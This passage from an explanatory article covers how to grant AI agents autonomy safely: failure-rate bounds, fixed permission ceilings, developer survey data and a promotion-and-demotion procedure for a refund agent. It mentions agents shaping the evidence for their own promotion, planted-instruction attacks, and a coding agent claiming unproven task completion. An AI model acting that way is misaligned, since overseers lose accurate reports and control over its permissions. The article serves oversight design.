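If the record is long enough to put p below 0.1%, the limit rises to $10,000.

The rule also gives the length of record the shop needs. After n clean actions, the upper bound on p is about 3/n, so n must be at least about 3 × q × L / c. The losses in this table are invented, but they show how quickly the requirement grows.

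| Action class | Loss from one harmful action | Highest acceptable p | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a help page | $50 | 20% | 14 |
| Refunding a lost parcel | $200 | 5% | 59 |
| Changing the checkout page | $20,000 | 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| Migrating the customer database | $2 million | 0.0005% | about 600,000 |

An agent with 299 clean actions in each of the four classes would have an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate in each class. That justifies dropping review for help pages and refunds, but not for the checkout page or the database. At one database migration a month, the agent would need 50,000 years to earn autonomy for migrations.

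The 5% limit is the error rate below which reviewing every refund costs more than it saves. In a month with 1,000 refunds, a 5% error rate means 50 wrong refunds, which cost the shop 50 × $200 = $10,000 if nobody reviews them. Reviewing every refund halves that loss to $5,000 but costs another $5,000, so the total is the same.

The shop could use its best estimate of p instead of the upper bound. Under the Beta model, an agent with 50 clean actions has an expected failure rate of 1.9%, which would raise the limit from $172 to $520. This would minimise average costs if the model's starting assumption and all the other premises were true. Nobody can be sure that they are, so it makes sense to use the more cautious upper bound.

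Under this rule, careless review raises the limit even though the agent is no safer. If reviewers catch only 5% of harmful actions, the limit after 50 clean actions rises from $172 to about $1,720. The higher limit is correct in the narrow sense that dropping such a weak review loses very little. But the agent may be too dangerous for the task with or without review. The shop should either find a check that works or stop giving the agent the task.

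Averages are also a poor guide to losses that could close the business. A shop that can't survive losing $2 million shouldn't accept even a small chance of it to avoid paying $5 per review. Mistakes can cluster too. If the carrier's system wrongly lists every parcel as lost for a day, an agent could issue hundreds of bad refunds before anyone notices. A daily cap on total refunds, enforced by the payment system, would limit that loss regardless of the agent's record.

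### Limits that no record can raise

A different approach starts with a cap of this kind. Its supporters would set an agent's permissions by what it could damage, enforce them outside the agent, and never relax them because of good behaviour.

Such limits don't depend on predicting the agent's behavior. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it was never given, however cleverly it reasons, so the protection should last as agents become more capable. The paper also argues that permissions can fit an agent's task more closely than an employee's. Security engineers have wanted since the 1970s to give each user only the access that the current task requires, but companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could change an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives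 as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions each time.

Ordinary mistakes may happen at a fairly steady rate, but an attacker chooses when to strike. An agent with 10,000 clean actions may never have met a planted instruction, and giving it more autonomy makes it a more attractive target. Zhang and Zhang therefore argue that successful work shows competence but doesn't show that an agent can resist such an attack. Jha and colleagues surveyed research on coding agents and found that the risks grow with an agent's authority, while most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. Such a defence may fail just when the agent can do the most harm.

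The evidence for giving an agent more autonomy also has a conflict of interest. Zhang and Zhang note that test results, error rates and histories often come from the same session that would gain authority. An agent that can influence this evidence partly controls its own permissions.

Their solution is a fixed ceiling, B, which a person sets when granting the permission. The agent's current authority may shrink at any time and may grow when there is suitable evidence, but the system always applies

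active authority = proposed authority ∩ B,

where ∩ means whatever the two have in common. If the ceiling allows refunds up to $200 and an excellent record leads the scoring system to propose $500, the agent can still refund only $200.

Zhang and Zhang prove that, if four conditions hold, no protected action can have an effect outside the ceiling. Every such action must pass through a monitor, the monitor's description of each action must cover everything the action does, the agent must be unable to alter the monitor, and any authority the agent passes on must also stay within a ceiling set by a person. The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from these conditions. The paper contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how often real systems would meet the conditions.

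Controls in real use can fail to meet the conditions without anyone noticing. Jarmak built a queue that was supposed to hold every action requiring a person's approval, but later found that some scripts carried on when a required component was missing.

Even a perfectly enforced ceiling doesn't prevent bad actions that fall below it. An agent with a $200 limit can still repeatedly refund the wrong customers. The ceiling is also hard to choose. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a high one offers little protection, while a low one interrupts useful work. Each interruption also adds to the approval requests that people learn to click through.

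Despite these weaknesses, Zhang and Zhang accept a role for the record. They would let an agent earn more authority below the ceiling, but object to performance raising the ceiling itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It allows standing permissions for routine, low-stakes, easily reversed tasks, based on a reputation score, but recommends that permissions in areas such as healthcare adapt to the risk.

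By this standard, AWS's pattern lacks a fixed ceiling. A gateway outside the agent checks every tool call, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any that allow it. But a promotion removes some of the forbidding rules, and an agent on the top tier has full access. The pattern does stop an agent from borrowing a more trusted agent's permissions, because when one agent delegates an action to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies.

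The disagreement is about what may justify raising a ceiling. Under Zhang and Zhang's model, a person can always issue a new grant with a higher ceiling, and a manager who has watched an agent work flawlessly for a year will be tempted to do so. It is safer to raise a ceiling only when the possible damage has fallen, for example because engineers added a backup that the agent can't reach. The backup certainly lowers L, whereas another clean month lowers the estimate of p only if all the other premises hold.

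### What developers ask for

Developers seem to want both reliable agents and firm limits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 people who use coding agents what would make them willing to grant more autonomy. The researchers sorted 175 of the answers into categories, and an answer could belong to several.

| What developers asked for | Share of answers |
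|---|---|
| Reliable: does the work correctly and checks it | 66% |
| Observable: shows what it does and why | 35% |
| Bounded: works within permissions and safeguards | 34% |
| Reversible: its mistakes can be contained or undone | 19% |
| At least one of observable, bounded and reversible | 59% |

One developer would give an agent broad freedom if it were hard for the agent "to create a large, silent failure". A good record can support part of the case for more autonomy, but an agent with a perfect history may still have no log that people can read and no way to undo what it does.

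Developers don't currently match an agent's autonomy very closely to its record or to the damage it could do. In a statistical model of how much autonomy they grant, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work, such as documentation and security, explained about 2%. Most of the rest was unexplained. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so many of the others probably couldn't calculate a trust score.

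The survey also shows why approval is a weak substitute for limits. It found that 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, and 21% did so for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files. People who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more without looking closely, but were no more likely to use other safeguards.

These are the developers' own accounts of their habits, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. The researchers discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions as careless, duplicate or otherwise unusable. The 59% also measures what people say they want, which may not make agents safer.

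### A promotion procedure

A shop can't get full proof that an agent is ready for promotion beforehand, because some of the evidence appears only after the agent has started to act alone. Koopman and Wagner describe the same problem for self-driving cars. They would allow a company to deploy a car when testing and careful engineering give good reason to expect it to be safe, even if much uncertainty remains. In return, the company must monitor the cars closely, respond to near misses without waiting for crashes, and have a culture in which safety problems get fixed. They reject the argument that a car can start out worse because updates will fix it later.

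An agent that issues refunds can start under similar terms, since its mistakes do far less harm than a car's. The following procedure uses this agent as an example.

1. Choose one action class and define a correct outcome. The shop chooses refunds of up to $200 for parcels that the carrier has confirmed as lost. A refund is correct if the right customer receives the right amount once. Jarmak explains why the class should be narrow: hundreds of clean service restarts show nothing about whether an agent can safely replace the credentials that other systems depend on.

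2. Set the required failure rate before looking at the record. With a $5 review that catches half of the mistakes, the limit is 5%, so the agent needs 59 correct refunds out of 59, or 92 out of 93. Jarmak traces one proposal for a threshold of about 95% to a practitioner's article that reports no measurements behind it. It happens to fit this case, but it would be far too low for changes to the checkout page.

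3. Pin the version. The shop fixes the model, instructions, tools and stored memory for the whole test. If somebody has to change one of these, the new version should first pass release tests like AWS's, which include attempts to hijack the agent or steal data. It can then start work under supervision, but the shop should count its refunds separately.

4. Record every proposal, including those that people edit, reject or leave until they expire. Jarmak warns that a record of executed actions alone leaves out many of the failures. The shop should also keep the edits, so that it can see which ones corrected the amount of a refund.

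5. Check the outcomes independently. The shop compares each refund with the bank's and the carrier's records, not with the agent's report. The result of a check matters as well as its existence. Khan and K S's prototype detects that a test ran but not whether the code passed, so a failed test counts as proof.

6. Add seeded tests. The shop mixes in requests for parcels that have already arrived and for orders that it has already refunded. AWS judges its seeded cases by which tools the agent uses and in what order, because the agent's wording varies from run to run. The results should stay out of the record of real refunds, or a team could improve the record by planting easy cases.

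7. Decide by the confidence bound, and move the agent up one level. The agent qualifies if the lower bound on its success rate is at least 95%, even if another agent has a higher average. A named person then approves the promotion. Jarmak suggests testing whether the people in charge understand the agent, by asking them to predict what an action will affect and to find the way to undo it before they see the answer.

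8. Keep checking, and set an expiry date. People continue to review a random sample and look into near misses, such as a duplicate refund that the bank rejected. After three months, the permission ends unless someone renews it with recent evidence. Without an expiry date, the agent would keep its permission by default even if everybody had stopped looking.

9. Demote quickly. A serious mistake, a failed seeded test or an unexplained change in the agent should restore human approval at once, with the investigation afterwards. The demotion must also cover actions that are already waiting. Shajari describes a trade that the system authorises and places in a queue just before the agent's limit falls. Unless the system checks the authorisation again at the moment of execution, the trade goes through under the old limit.

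10. Keep some actions under permanent approval. Jarmak puts irreversible actions with wide effects in this group, and no run of routine successes removes them from it. For the shop, these would include deleting customer data and changing the agent's own permissions.

The shop should practise demoting the agent before it has to. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems for controlling agents' permissions and found that few let users change or withdraw a permission they had already granted, though most of the five commercial agents it examined did. Even where users can do this, a missing component could mean that the change has no effect, as in Jarmak's approval queue. A drill in a test environment would show whether withdrawing a permission stops the agent from issuing the next refund.

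Steps 2 and 7 are the easiest to get wrong under pressure. If the agent makes a mistake after 58 correct refunds, someone will suggest leaving the mistake out because it was unusual. The shop should instead count the mistake and continue until the agent has 92 correct refunds out of 93. Its plan has to allow for this from the start.

Khan and K S propose a similar ladder for coding agents, from suggesting code (L0) to merging and deploying it unattended (L4). Each level requires more evidence. At L2, for example, every claim that a task is finished must either have proof or carry a warning, and an agent loses its level when its measurements get worse. Their proposed target for L3 is proof for at least 95% of completed items, while the agent in their sessions had proof for 42%. Data from one developer can't show whether 95% is enough, but an agent like theirs would have to start much lower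 on the ladder.

### Laws and standards

An organisation may also have legal duties that apply regardless of its own calculations. Khan and K S compare their evidence requirements with several frameworks. They summarise Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems, as requiring effective human oversight by people who understand a system's outputs and can decide not to use them. They describe NIST's risk management framework as four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) that call for measurable and documented risk management.

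Neither summary mentions a good record as grounds for less oversight. The summaries are too brief to settle the legal question, and Khan and K S say their comparison isn't legal advice. But a trust score wouldn't satisfy the duty in Article 14 as they describe it, because a score of 96 doesn't help a person understand a particular decision or give her a way to reject it. The measurements behind the score fit better in NIST's framework, as part of the evidence about a risk, though measuring a risk doesn't make it acceptable.

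A person's formal approval may not satisfy such a duty either. Jarmak cites a framework by Sterz and colleagues, written with Article 14 in mind, under which an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, the freedom to use her own judgement, and the intention to do the job. Jarmak also cites Green's study of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies assign them, and that institutions should have to justify using the algorithm in the first place. Code review may be an exception, because a reviewer can run the code and delay the merge. If a reviewer has sixty refunds to approve in an hour, the shop would need to show that she can actually stop a bad one.
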